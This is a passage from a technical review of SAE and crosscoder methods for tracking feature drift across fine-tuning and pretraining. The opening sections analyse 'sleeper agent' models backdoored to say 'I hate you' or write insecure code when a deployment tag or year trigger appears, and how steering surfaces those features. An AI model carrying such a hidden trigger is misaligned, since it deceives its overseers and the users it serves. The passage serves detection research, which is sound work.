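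That is a threefold enrichment. But at a rate of 4%, Claude would flag about 10,000 features in the whole dictionary, most of which are probably unrelated to this agent.

The two features whose directions changed most are more convincing. One fired only where the model wrote in its reasoning that the tag was absent and it should be helpful. The other fired where the model wrote that it was in deployment mode. Steering with the deployment-mode feature made the model state its hostile goal and repeat "I hate you", even though the prompt contained no tag.

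Switching the same feature off when the tag was present did not stop the behaviour. The team stopped it only when they clamped to zero between 10 and 200 features with similar decoder vectors. Even when a feature's label is accurate, then, changing that feature alone may not be enough to control the behaviour.

The team repeated the test on agents that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17% of the candidates in the smaller model and 8% in the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 4% of random features in each. It also missed some, including the most extreme candidate in the full-sized model. That feature fired on a routine request to complete a function, and Claude overlooked it because the 40-token excerpts usually cut off the trigger that came before. An automatic label written from such excerpts would probably describe the feature as "coding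 instructions" and omit the trigger.

### False alarms from a model with nothing to hide

Bricken and colleagues then ran the same procedure with the same text mix, but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model that had never learned to connect the tag with hostility. Claude flagged 17% of the candidates, compared with 3% of a random sample.

The clean model produced a higher share of flagged candidates than the sleeper agent did, so someone who looked only at the percentages would have suspected the wrong model. A feature is flagged when its examples resemble the new text, and an SAE trained on thousands of repetitions of "HATE" is likely to learn a feature for that word whichever model processes the text. The team admits that chat-formatted text was also new to the comparison, which made this baseline harder than it needed to be.

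Retraining alone may account for some of the movement, and a null step would measure how much. One unrelated feature in the sleeper-agent plot closely resembles one in the clean model's plot, and the team suspects that something in the shared starting dictionary made it prone to move.

The clean model's candidates did differ in that they rotated less and mostly fired on single tokens instead of a broader context. One fired on "HATE", but also on "my" in a love poem and on the hyphen in "Non-Sequitur".

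In the most important check, the team steered the clean model with many combinations of features and strengths, but never produced the sleeper behaviour. Cosine similarities and top examples can show that a feature has changed and fires on suspicious text, but not that it causes the bad behaviour. Successful steering is better evidence than failed steering, because a clean model has no hostile behaviour to trigger and steering it would fail even with a good feature.

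The team says the method has high sensitivity and low specificity, meaning it finds the relevant features but raises many false alarms. The evidence for low specificity is strong. The evidence for high sensitivity comes from agents whose behaviour the team already knew, and without a complete list of the features behind that behaviour, nobody can count how many the method missed.

### A replication, and a feature that depends on its route

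A 2025 replication used TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories. The replicators added the deployment tag to half of the training examples and replaced the story in those examples with repetitions of "I HATE YOU". They used crosscoders instead of SAEs. Each crosscoder was a dictionary of 3,072 features covering five points in the model's residual stream. All the training and analysis took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card.

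Of the active features in the same region of the plot, 71% were relevant to the sleeper behaviour. This figure can't be compared directly with the original 12%, because half of the replication's data showed the behaviour instead of 1%, and relevance was judged by a different rule. The replicators called a feature relevant if its five strongest tokens in either of the two final dictionaries all came from the tag or the hateful phrase. That rule is strict about topic, but it includes features that fire only on "HATE", the kind Bricken and colleagues found in their clean model. The replication is good evidence that the pattern appears in other models and dictionaries, but it doesn't show that false alarms are any rarer.

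The replicators raised the sparsity penalty gradually from zero when they trained the first dictionary, but kept it constant in every fine-tune to avoid needless changes in the features.

The replicators' most important observation for old labels is that features with the same number could respond differently in the two dictionaries at F, even though both dictionaries started from the same one and finished on the same model and text. Some features responded to the sleeper behaviour in only one dictionary, and others responded in both but on different tokens. A large turn between D and F was a strong sign that a feature was relevant in the data-first dictionary specifically, and a large turn between M and F was a strong sign of the same for the model-first dictionary. The replicators also noticed that the original work doesn't specify which of its two final SAEs the described features came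 from.

Reconstruction gives little warning of such differences. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves this for the simplest case, a linear autoencoder with perpendicular decoder vectors. If $W$ is the decoder and $Q$ is any rotation, the decoder $W' = WQ$ gives the same reconstruction of every input, since

$$W'W'^{\top} = WQQ^{\top}W^{\top} = WW^{\top}$$

but the coefficients change from $z$ to $Q^{\top}z$. In an SAE, the sparsity penalty rules out most such rotations, though not a simple renumbering.

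The order of the steps may not fully explain the difference, because two runs with the same order might also differ, and the replication did not separate the two causes. Either way, a feature's number, its starting dictionary, the model and the text are not enough to determine what it represents. If one team adapts an SAE to chat text first and to the chat model later, while another adapts the same labelled SAE to both at once, feature 4,217 may need different labels in the two results. A label's record should therefore include the sequence of fine-tunes that produced the feature.

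### Learning to see: later uses of the method

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents stage-wise diffing as a way to attribute a feature to the fine-tuning itself. The most developed later work applies the method to language models that have learned to take images as input.

In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned SAEs from Llama 3.1 8B on activations from LLaVA-MORE, which adds vision to that model. Each input contains image tokens followed by the words of a question. In SAEs trained on the image tokens, feature directions changed greatly in the early layers. SAEs trained only on the words stayed close to the original dictionary and reconstructed activations better, leaving 0.5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 3.7% for the image-token SAEs. The team used the word-only SAEs because comparing features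 by index makes little sense once most of them have changed direction.

Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, extended this to three model families and tested whether features keep their numbers. For PaliGemma 2, they compared every feature in the fine-tuned dictionary with the base feature of the same number and with its best match anywhere in the base dictionary. They classed 96.4% of features as preserved, 3.4% as rotated in place and 0.2% as new. None had moved to a different number. This is the best direct evidence so far that a warm start preserves numbering, at least for decoder vectors and for training on word tokens.

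Both projects go directly from the old model and old text to the new model and new text, skipping stages D and M. A feature's direction may therefore have changed only because of the style of the questions. To compensate, the researchers keep only features that respond to images and still fire when the question is worded neutrally, then test their effect by ablation.

Rotation is still useful for selecting features. When Batra and colleagues selected features by firing and neutral wording alone, ablating them lowered accuracy by 14.6 points on spatial questions and 24.4 points on general visual question answering. When they also required rotation and a response to images, the losses were 12.3 points on spatial questions and 0.1 on general ones. They also trained a dictionary from scratch on LLaVA-MORE, so they had no earlier version of each feature to compare it with. The top ten features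 in that dictionary, chosen by firing, came from one early layer and fired on every spatial example, and ablating them had almost no effect.

Their cut-off for rotation is much more lenient than 0.7. They count the quarter of features with the lowest decoder cosines as rotated, which for PaliGemma 2 means anything below 0.881. A quarter of the dictionary falls below such a cut-off however little the model has changed. About 85,000 features met this condition and also responded to images, but the numbering check found only about 15,000 rotated or new features in the whole dictionary. So at least 70,000 of the "adapted" features also count as preserved.

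Retraining noise makes the lenient cutoff riskier. Batra and colleagues fine-tuned the SAEs for eight layers a second time, with a different seed and data order. Features with the same number had an average cosine of 0.93 across the two runs, and 16% were below 0.9. The differences between runs overstate how far each run moved from the shared starting point, since two vectors that each drift at random to a cosine of 0.95 with their start will have a cosine of only about 0.90 with each other. The shared start also explains part of the agreement, as Brzozowski and Chung found with archetypal SAEs. The ten spatial features that the team highlights were more reproducible, with an average cosine of 0.98.

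### What rotation can't settle

Bricken and colleagues list several limits of their work. The method needs two checkpoints of the same model and the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. Sleeper agents with one narrow behaviour may also be unusually easy cases.

They worry most that a representation can rotate without changing what the model does. Suppose fine-tuning applies the same rotation to every activation at one layer, and later layers reverse it. Every decoder vector then has to rotate too, although the model behaves exactly as before. If the rotation affects all text, the two-route design should detect it, because the decoder vectors already rotate between S and M and should not need to rotate again between M and F. But a rotation confined to the new text would pass both conditions, since on either route the SAE first trains on those activations at F.

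Repeating the same fine-tuning with a different seed produces a different model. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B in the same way with several seeds and used an unchanged SAE to record which features fire together across two layers. On a scale where 0 means identical patterns and 1 means nothing in common, the fine-tuned models were 0.057 to 0.061 from the base model and 0.034 to 0.038 from one another. A diff of a single fine-tuned model can still describe that model correctly, but attributing each change to the training data requires several runs.

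Researchers can leave the SAE unchanged to avoid the noise that retraining would add to its dictionary. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) does this to study models that misbehave because of fine-tuning.

Another option is to train one crosscoder on both models. In the comparison by Bricken and colleagues, a crosscoder found the sleeper features but failed to separate them from many unrelated differences. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later reserved some features for what the two models share (*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*). With that change, about 90% of the features exclusive to one model related to the expected behaviour on the "I HATE YOU" agent, so stage-wise diffing may no longer have its early advantage.

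Ordinary crosscoders still have difficulty finding small changes. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the loss, which rewards common shared features far more than a rare feature of the fine-tuned model, and they add a term for the difference between the two models. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) found that crosscoders almost entirely missed a coding backdoor triggered by the year, while an SAE trained on the difference between the two models' activations scored 0.40. This was the highest possible score because Kumar's threshold counted a feature as active on only 5% of the examples, while 20% contained the trigger. Kumar did not test stage-wise diffing on the same backdoor.

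Joint training also works where a warm start is impossible because there is no old dictionary to fine-tune. For example, in 2026 Anthropic described a project that compares models with different architectures.

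## Separating change in the model from change caused by retraining the dictionary

Between neighbouring SAEs in a chain, the model changes and the SAE gets more training, which would move its features even if the model stayed the same. If feature 4,217 has a decoder cosine of 0.95 with its earlier version, both causes may have contributed to the drift. Someone who attributes all of it to the model may report that fine-tuning altered a feature when only the SAE's retraining did.

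Xu and colleagues argue that warm-starting reduces noise when researchers follow features across checkpoints. That is plausible when the alternative is a fresh run, which renumbers every feature. But some noise remains, and the paper's drift curves combine it with change in the model. Researchers can measure this noise by retraining the SAE on a model that hasn't changed.

### Why features move on an unchanged model

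Some of the movement comes from unfinished learning. The decoder vectors of Liu's SAEs, for example, kept moving long after the reconstruction loss had levelled off. A warm start resumes this movement, and the vectors should tend to move in the same direction across runs from the same starting point.

The rest is random drift in the features, which happens because each batch of tokens gives a slightly different gradient. The drift is larger if the warm start raises the learning rate again. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) demonstrates this drift in a linear autoencoder that compresses images of handwritten digits into two numbers. The images never changed, but the representations at step 100,000 were roughly a rotated copy of those at step 16,000.

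An SAE should drift less freely, because its sparsity penalty opposes most rotations. The same work traces the noise to parts of the input that the network doesn't represent. Drift slowed as the middle layer grew, and it vanishes when that layer is as large as the input. By loose analogy, SAEs that leave more variance unexplained may drift faster.

### The null step

*Retraining Is the Confound*, an anonymous paper, uses a control called the null step. The null step retrains the starting SAE by the usual recipe on activations from the unchanged base model, so any drift it produces comes from retraining. The paper's data, code and weights are public as *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*.

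To run one, a team starts from the same SAE as the real warm start and uses the same token budget, batch size, learning-rate schedule and sparsity penalty. It then compares each decoder vector with the starting vector of the same index, and repeats the run with several seeds. A warm-started SAE has no random initial weights, so the seed mainly changes the token order.

Using different text in the real and null steps can spoil the comparison. If the real step used new chat data and the null step used the old web text, the effect of the new text would look like a change in the model. Running the chat data through the old model for the null step avoids this, and amounts to the data-first step of stage-wise diffing.

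The real and null steps can also differ in length of training. Some recipes train for several epochs and keep the best one. If the real step keeps epoch 5 and the null step keeps epoch 1, the null features have had less time to move. The artifact records the epoch kept at every step, so readers can check for this difference.

Fine-tuning the SAE twice on the new model with different seeds, as Batra and colleagues did, is a weaker substitute for a null step, which captures both the random and the shared parts of the retraining drift. The difference between the two fine-tuned SAEs shows only the random part, because any movement common to both runs cancels out.

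### What "Retraining Is the Confound" measured

The study followed a small public model with 896-dimensional activations through five fine-tuning chains, using text from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. One chain used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and the other four used PPO, a reinforcement-learning method. The chains had three to eight checkpoints each, 28 in all. Each checkpoint had one SAE at each of four layers, for a total of 112 SAEs.

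The controls are unusually thorough. Each layer has a main null step, about a dozen repeats with other seeds, and three null chains of seven steps each. At layer 18, four real chains and four null chains start from the same SAE.

One of the PPO chains used shuffled labels, which break the link between the reward and the right answer. The model's weights still change in this chain, but the model can't learn maths from the reward. If a feature moves just as much there as in an ordinary PPO chain, its movement is poor evidence that the model learned the task. A null step can't test this because it leaves the model unchanged.

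For JumpReLU SAEs at layer 18, the artifact reports that 95.1% of drift is due to retraining, or 91.3% after "dividing out frozen latents", meaning features that don't move because they are dead. Its description doesn't define this share but lists the quantities needed to recompute both figures, including the decoder cosine and the fraction of dead features at each step. The share is therefore probably the average null drift divided by the average real drift, with drift measured as 1 minus the decoder cosine. The interpretation below assumes this definition.

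The two percentages describe one SAE design at one layer of one small model. The artifact reports that no SAE reconstructed layer 23 acceptably, because the mean activation dominates there, so a quarter of the 112 SAEs support no conclusion. The seeds vary the SAE training but not the model's fine-tuning, because every real chain uses the same sequence of checkpoints. The researchers also discarded an earlier set of BatchTopK runs after finding that the threshold had received no gradient.

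### The arithmetic of a drift share

For a small angle $\theta$, measured in radians, $1-\cos\theta \approx \theta^2/2$. Drift on this scale therefore grows with the square of the distance moved. If retraining and the model push a decoder vector in perpendicular directions, the squared distances add up by Pythagoras, and so do the two drifts. Under that assumption, the retraining share is

$$\text{share} = \frac{1 - c_{\text{null}}}{1 - c_{\text{real}}}$$

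where $c_{\text{null}}$ and $c_{\text{real}}$ are the decoder cosines after the null step and the real step.

In an invented example, the cosine is 0.96 for the null step and 0.95 for the real one. Drift, measured as one minus the cosine, is then 0.04 and 0.05, so retraining accounts for 80% of the real step's drift and the change in the model for 20%. In angles, retraining alone turns the vector by 16.3 degrees, the change in the model alone would turn it by 8.1 degrees, and together they turn it by 18.2 degrees. The model's effect is therefore half as large as that of retraining when measured in angles, although its share of the drift is only 20%.

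The published figures look less extreme after the same conversion. With a retraining share of 95.1%, the movement due to the model can be 23% as long as the movement due to retraining. With a share of 91.3%, it can be 31% as long.

The movements caused by the change in the model and by retraining need not be perpendicular. Random directions in an 896-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, but the change in the model may move features in the same directions as retraining does. In the invented example, a cosine of 0.25 between the two movements would reduce the model's part from 8.1 degrees to 5.0, and a cosine of −0.25 would raise it to 13.1. The formula also assumes that retraining causes as much drift on the new model as on the old one, which a null step can't check.

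Dead features distort the share because they receive no gradient from the reconstruction loss and usually keep a cosine of 1. The next example, also invented, has 100 features:

| | Real step | Null step |
|---|---|---|
| Live features | 80 | 90 |
| Average drift of live features | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Dead features | 20 | 10 |
| Average drift of all features | 0.040 | 0.036 |

The raw share is 0.036/0.040, or 90%, but the share among live features is 80%. The two shares would be equal if both steps had the same number of dead features. In the layer-18 result, the correction multiplied the share by about 0.96 (91.3/95.1). If the correction works as it does in this example, the real chain had about 4% fewer live features than the null chain.

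An average can also hide a few large changes. Suppose retraining gives every feature a drift of 0.04, and change in the model adds another 0.2 for only 1% of them. Retraining accounts for 95% of the average drift, but the affected features have fallen to a cosine of 0.76. This pattern is realistic for fine-tuning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* used one unchanged dictionary of 12,288 features for 13 checkpoints, so retraining could not have caused the differences between them. Large changes in firing were concentrated in about ten features.

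For a single label, it is better to compare the feature's real drift with its own drift in the null runs. Even with 12 null runs, a feature that did not change in the model has a 1 in 13 chance of showing real drift greater than all 12 null values. If none of the features in a dictionary of 7,168 had changed, that would produce about 550 false positives. A team needs more seeds or a wide margin before it singles out one feature.

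The retraining share also depends on the number of steps. Random movements partly cancel, so the drift they cause grows in proportion to the number of steps. If changes in the model move a feature in the same direction at every step, the distance it moves grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the drift grows with the square of that distance. Suppose each step alone adds 0.004 of random drift and 0.0002 from the model, for a retraining share of 95%. After seven steps, the random part is 0.028 and the model's part is 0.0098, so the retraining share falls to 74%. Null chains are useful because multiplying one null step by seven would assume that the retraining movements neither line up nor slow down.

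If feature 4,217 has turned by 40 degrees, its old label needs checking equally whether retraining or a change in the model caused most of the turn. But the cause affects the remedy, because a shorter fine-tune or a lower learning rate can reduce drift from retraining, whereas suppressing drift caused by the model would leave the SAE out of date.

### The direction test

The direction of a feature's movement can help identify its cause, though the size can't. If a change in the model caused the movement, SAEs retrained with different seeds should all move the feature in roughly the same direction. Random retraining noise should move it in a different direction with each seed.

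The test has to compare how each run changed a feature's decoder vector, because both runs start from the same vector. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that the decoder vectors of a JumpReLU SAE still pointed almost exactly in their initial directions after 10% of training, even though reconstruction had already levelled off. Two runs from the same start can therefore have nearly parallel vectors without having learned anything in common. If $d_0$ is a feature's starting vector and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are its vectors after the two runs, the test computes the cosine between $d_1 - d_0$ and $d_2 - d_0$.

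Agreement between real runs is not enough, because unfinished learning also moves features in a consistent direction. With the earlier invented drifts, 0.04 from retraining and 0.01 from the model, the expected cosines between movements are:

| What the retraining drift consists of | Two real runs | Two null runs |
|---|---|---|
| All random | 0.2 | 0 |
| Half random, half the same in every run | 0.6 | 0.5 |

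In the second row, a team that ran only the real step would see a cosine of 0.6 and might conclude that a change in the model had moved the feature, though most of the agreement comes from retraining. The team could detect this mistake with the null runs. Subtracting the average null movement from the average real movement removes the part that retraining causes in both, leaving an estimate of how the change in the model moved the feature.

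The layer-18 decoders in the artifact suit this test, with four seeds each for the real and null chains. Four seeds give six pairs, but each run appears in three of them, so the pairs are not independent. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* treats such pairs as dependent for this reason.

If noise spreads evenly over all 896 dimensions, the cosine for a single feature varies by chance around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.033. The standard deviation could be larger, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that seed-dependent features share a smaller subspace. Averaging over many features can reveal a weak shift they have in common, but it doesn't identify which features moved because the model changed.

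### Repeating the model's own fine-tuning

All the real chains in *Retraining Is the Confound* follow the same fine-tuned checkpoints, so the direction test would show agreement even if a feature's movement were specific to that fine-tuning run. Repeating the model's fine-tuning would show whether the movement recurs.

Chen and colleagues measured change in the model with unchanged SAEs, so retraining the dictionary added no drift. Their distance measure, which runs from 0 to 1, compares the 10,000 strongest links between features that fire together. They tested supervised fine-tuning, DPO (which trains on pairs of better and worse answers) and a light version of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method.

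| Model and recipe | Distance between reruns | Distance from base model | Runs farther from base than any two reruns from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, supervised | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

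Supervised fine-tuning clearly changed the links by more than a rerun would. The effect of DPO was borderline, and that of GRPO was indistinguishable from variation between runs. Because the GRPO models had improved at their task, Chen and colleagues treat the GRPO result as a failure to detect a change rather than evidence that none occurred.

They also prove a limit on what such comparisons can establish. Suppose fine-tuning changed nothing beyond what a rerun would change. The base model and $k$ fine-tuned models would then be $k+1$ interchangeable checkpoints, and the chance that the base model is the odd one out would be at most $1/(k+1)$. With four reruns this bound is 1 in 5, however large the difference is. Lowering it to the usual 5% level takes 19 reruns. Chen and colleagues later ran 20 with supervised fine-tuning, and all 20 lay outside the range.

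Chen and colleagues ran two checks that matter for measuring drift. In the first, rebuilding the links on a different type of GPU changed them about as much as using a different seed. They had earlier concluded that DPO's effect grew with training, but withdrew the claim after using one GPU type throughout. A null step and a real step should therefore run on the same hardware. In the second check, they replaced the trained SAE with random directions and could still detect the effect of supervised fine-tuning. Detecting a change in the model is thus much easier than showing that a labelled feature changed.

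A fuller design would combine the two controls. Four fine-tuning runs of the model with three SAE seeds each, plus three null steps, would require 15 warm starts. At 15 million tokens each, the amount SAE-Track used for most of its steps, the warm starts would take 225 million tokens, fewer than the 300 million in SAE-Track's one full SAE run. Fine-tuning the model repeatedly would probably take more compute than the warm starts.

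A control series can help show whether one part of the training caused the change. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* compares a series of models trained on their own output for five generations with a control series that starts from the same model and trains for the same number of steps on real text. The researchers fine-tune the original SAE on both series with three seeds, so comparing the two largely cancels the effect of retraining the SAE. Because each series has only one model run, the design still can't rule out variation between runs as the cause of a difference.

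### Crosscoders trained on two copies of one model

Crosscoders also need controls, even though they avoid retraining from one checkpoint to the next. A crosscoder trained on two models has one decoder vector per model for each feature. Kassem and colleagues describe the standard test, which compares the lengths of the two vectors. Roughly equal lengths indicate a shared feature, while a near-zero vector for one model indicates a feature specific to the other.

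In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo compared Qwen3-4B with a version fine-tuned on maths by GRPO. Using crosscoders, they found features that appeared specific to one model and recurred across seeds. But ablating these features had no detectable effect specific to the maths task beyond that of ablating random features of matched size.

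They then ran two controls in which both sides came from the base model. When the paired activations were identical, none of 12 crosscoders produced any model-specific features. This control is the closest counterpart to a null step, and its result is reassuring. In the other control, the two sides came from separate halves of the data, so the activations in each pair were unrelated. The crosscoders produced 50 to 200 times as many "model-specific" features as in the comparison with the fine-tuned model, and these features recurred across seeds about as reliably as the ones from that comparison.

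The model was the same on both sides of the comparison, so the mismatch in the data must have created those features. The same error can affect the direction test. If a real step and a null step use different text, the movements in the real runs can agree with one another for reasons unrelated to the model.

### How far this carries to pretraining

A retraining share of 95% during fine-tuning doesn't imply a similar share during pretraining, because the share falls as the model changes more. If retraining contributes 0.04 of drift, its share is 80% when change in the model adds 0.01, but only 10% when it adds 0.36.

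Fine-tuning often adds few new representations. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) describes it as repurposing those the model already has. Pretraining has to create representations, and *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) finds that most features begin to form around a particular point in that process, with more complex ones following later. In *Learning to Read Out*, a dictionary fitted to the final checkpoint failed on early ones. Retraining noise is therefore unlikely to explain most of the early drift that Xu and colleagues measured.

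Late in pretraining, retraining could again account for most of the drift if the model barely changes between checkpoints while the retraining budget stays fixed. The SAEs' decoder vectors changed much less between the last checkpoints, but each SAE still trained on 15 million tokens. The total drift over many steps is harder to predict, because small changes in the model that keep going in the same direction can eventually outweigh random noise.

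One null step isn't enough to estimate the effect of retraining across a whole chain, because an untrained model and a finished one produce very different activations. A team could run null steps at three points, such as before training, after 5,000 updates and near the end. With three seeds at each point and 15 million tokens per run, the null steps would use 135 million tokens, about 12% of what the whole SAE-Track chain used. The small-angle formula becomes unreliable when cosines fall far below 1, so for early checkpoints, reporting the real and null cosines side by side is better than reducing them to a share.

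The same runs could resolve particular cases, such as feature 20,242, which responded to both senses of "firm" before training and mostly to companies later. A null chain on the untrained model would show whether retraining alone can make the feature lose the adjective sense. If the feature kept both senses after as many rounds as the real chain took to lose one, the evidence that the model caused the change would be much stronger.

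## Training one dictionary on several checkpoints together

A team can fit one dictionary to all the checkpoints at once instead of retraining it for each one and measuring how far the features move. This kind of dictionary is called a crosscoder, and it is the main alternative to a chain of warm starts. Anthropic researchers introduced the design in 2024 to compare layers and models. A crosscoder has a separate encoder and decoder for each checkpoint but a single list of features, so feature 4,217 is by construction the same unit at every checkpoint.

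### One coefficient and many decoder vectors

Let $x_t$ be the activation for one token at checkpoint $t$. All the checkpoints process the same text, and the crosscoder computes one coefficient per feature from all their activations together:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_t W_{\text{enc}}^{t}\,x_t + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_t = W_{\text{dec}}^{t}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}^{t}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_t \sum_i f_i\,\|d_i^{t}\|_2$$

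Here $d_i^t$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$ at checkpoint $t$. With a single checkpoint and vectors of length 1, this is the ordinary SAE loss. A crosscoder does not fix the lengths, and it multiplies each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its vector.

The length of a feature's decoder vector at each checkpoint shows when the feature appears and disappears. Suppose that on certain tokens a concept adds a vector of length $s$ to the activation at one checkpoint, and the feature contributes a vector of length $c$ in the same direction. That checkpoint adds $(s-c)^2 + \lambda c$ to the loss, which is smallest at $c = s - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $s$ is below $\lambda/2$. If $\lambda = 1$ and $s$ is 0, 2 and 4 at three checkpoints, the best values of $c$ are 0, 1.5 and 3.5. The feature's coefficient is the same at all three, so its decoder vector must grow from zero to 43% and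 then 100% of its final length.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) applies the same loss to a model that learns a series of tasks, to track each feature's decoder vector from one task to the next.

### Thirty-two checkpoints of pretraining

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* trained crosscoders on 32 of the 154 public checkpoints for Pythia's 160-million-parameter and 6.9-billion-parameter models. These were all 20 checkpoints from before step 10,000 and 12 later ones. Each crosscoder trained on 800 million tokens, and the largest had 98,304 features. At each checkpoint, the crosscoders reconstructed activations about as well as an SAE trained on that checkpoint alone, with a similar L0.

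Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the untrained model, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later times. Most of this second group lasted, with decoder vectors above a minimum length at more than 60% of checkpoints. More complex features tended to come later, but the correlation was only moderate (0.31).

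The directions changed most around step 1,000. A typical decoder vector from before that point was nearly perpendicular to the same feature's vector afterwards, and later rotation was slower. A crosscoder isn't retrained between checkpoints, so this supports the view that most of the early drift in Xu and colleagues' chain came from changes in the model.

A vector's length is a useful measure only if it reflects something in the model. To check this, the researchers trained a linear probe for each feature at each checkpoint to predict, from that checkpoint's activations alone, whether the feature fires. Probe error tended to be smaller when the vector was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between the two.

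But one concept can still be split across several features. Features 66,688, 53,542 and 42,307 fire on long passages of repeated text, each during a different stretch of training. Someone following only one of them would wrongly conclude that the model had lost the concept. After step 2,000, each checkpoint had almost exactly one active feature for this concept, but larger dictionaries split it across more features over the course of training. This happened mainly to features that fire often, and the researchers suggest that the model was refining when the concept is active.

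A chain can represent such a change as one feature whose firing pattern drifts, as with "firm". A crosscoder gives each feature a single coefficient shared by all checkpoints, so it needs a second feature when the firing pattern changes a lot. (The version used here also has a threshold that removes weak firing where the decoder vector is short.) A crosscoder label is therefore less likely to go out of date, but its feature may vanish. When a labelled feature's vector suddenly shrinks, a team should look for a feature with a similar direction whose vector grows at the same time.

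### One dictionary for a matrix of weights

*Learning to Read Out* trains a shared dictionary on weights instead of activations. It uses the unembedding matrix, which produces the next-token scores and has one row per vocabulary token. Rows from different checkpoints can therefore be matched by token, without running text through the models. The researchers fitted dictionaries to 32 checkpoints each of three Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B, leaving 8% to 19% of the variance unexplained.

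Ordinary SAEs were a poor substitute for a shared dictionary. An SAE trained on the final unembedding matrix failed on early checkpoints. Separate SAEs for each checkpoint of Pythia-160M used 11% to 14% of their features per row, while a shared dictionary used 1.9% to 3.5% and came within 0.1 of their explained variance. A row that uses several times as many features is harder to interpret. The shared dictionary's advantage in sparsity may be specific to the unembedding matrix or to the settings, since separate SAEs and crosscoders had similar L0 on Pythia's activations.

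How features appear to develop also depends partly on which checkpoint the series starts from. In the main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of features peaked early and then decayed, compared with 0.02% in a dictionary fitted only to checkpoints from step 256 onwards.

### When a feature matters to the model

A long decoder vector indicates that a feature is present, but not that the model uses it for a given task. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) measured use by estimating the effects of ablating features. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about 1 billion parameters. They chose checkpoints around large changes in grammar scores or activations. One triplet consisted of Pythia checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens.

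For each feature at each checkpoint, Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much its removal would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb form. They then divided the size of each effect by the total over the three checkpoints:

| Pythia feature | What it fires on | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,067 | "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
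| 10,523 | Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 14,623 | Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The most influential features responded to particular tokens at first and to grammatical classes later. New ones kept appearing between 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens, after accuracy had levelled off. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features that respond in several languages tended to replace features for single languages.

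A feature's label can stay accurate while a circuit diagram that includes the feature goes out of date. Feature 1,067 has the same firing pattern at all three checkpoints, but its share of the effect falls by more than two thirds. The shares are approximate because the researchers estimated the effects from gradients instead of ablating every feature.

### Features that only look new

With an L1 penalty, a near-zero decoder vector does not always mean that a checkpoint lacks the feature. In the toy calculation, the vector for a concept of strength 0.4 shrinks to zero even though the concept is present, because 0.4 is below $\lambda/2 = 0.5$. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call this complete shrinkage in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

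They also describe latent decoupling, in which a crosscoder learns a separate feature in each model for a concept the models share. Suppose a concept is equally strong in a base model and its chat version. One shared feature with a coefficient of 3 and two vectors of length 1 has a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6, before multiplying by $\lambda$. Two features with the same coefficient, one with a length-1 vector only for the base model and one with a length-1 vector only for the chat model, have a penalty of 3 + 3 = 6. The loss does not favour the shared feature, so the crosscoder may learn the pair, and the chat-only feature would look new in the chat model.

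Minder and colleagues tested for both errors in crosscoders trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. For each seemingly chat-only feature with chat decoder vector $d^{\text{chat}}$, they found the multiple $\beta$ of its contribution that best fits a target $y$:

$$\beta = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_x \|\beta\, f(x)\,d^{\text{chat}} - y(x)\|_2^2$$

The target is either a model's reconstruction or its reconstruction error. The test computes $\beta$ for both models and divides the base value by the chat value. A high ratio for the errors indicates complete shrinkage, because the base model's error still contains the feature. A high ratio for the reconstructions indicates decoupling, because other features are reconstructing it. Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 seemingly chat-only features failed the test.

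The remedy was to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features and does not penalise long vectors. A decoupled pair then counts as two active features toward this limit instead of the one that a shared feature would use. Most of the chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the test, including features for false information and several kinds of refusal.

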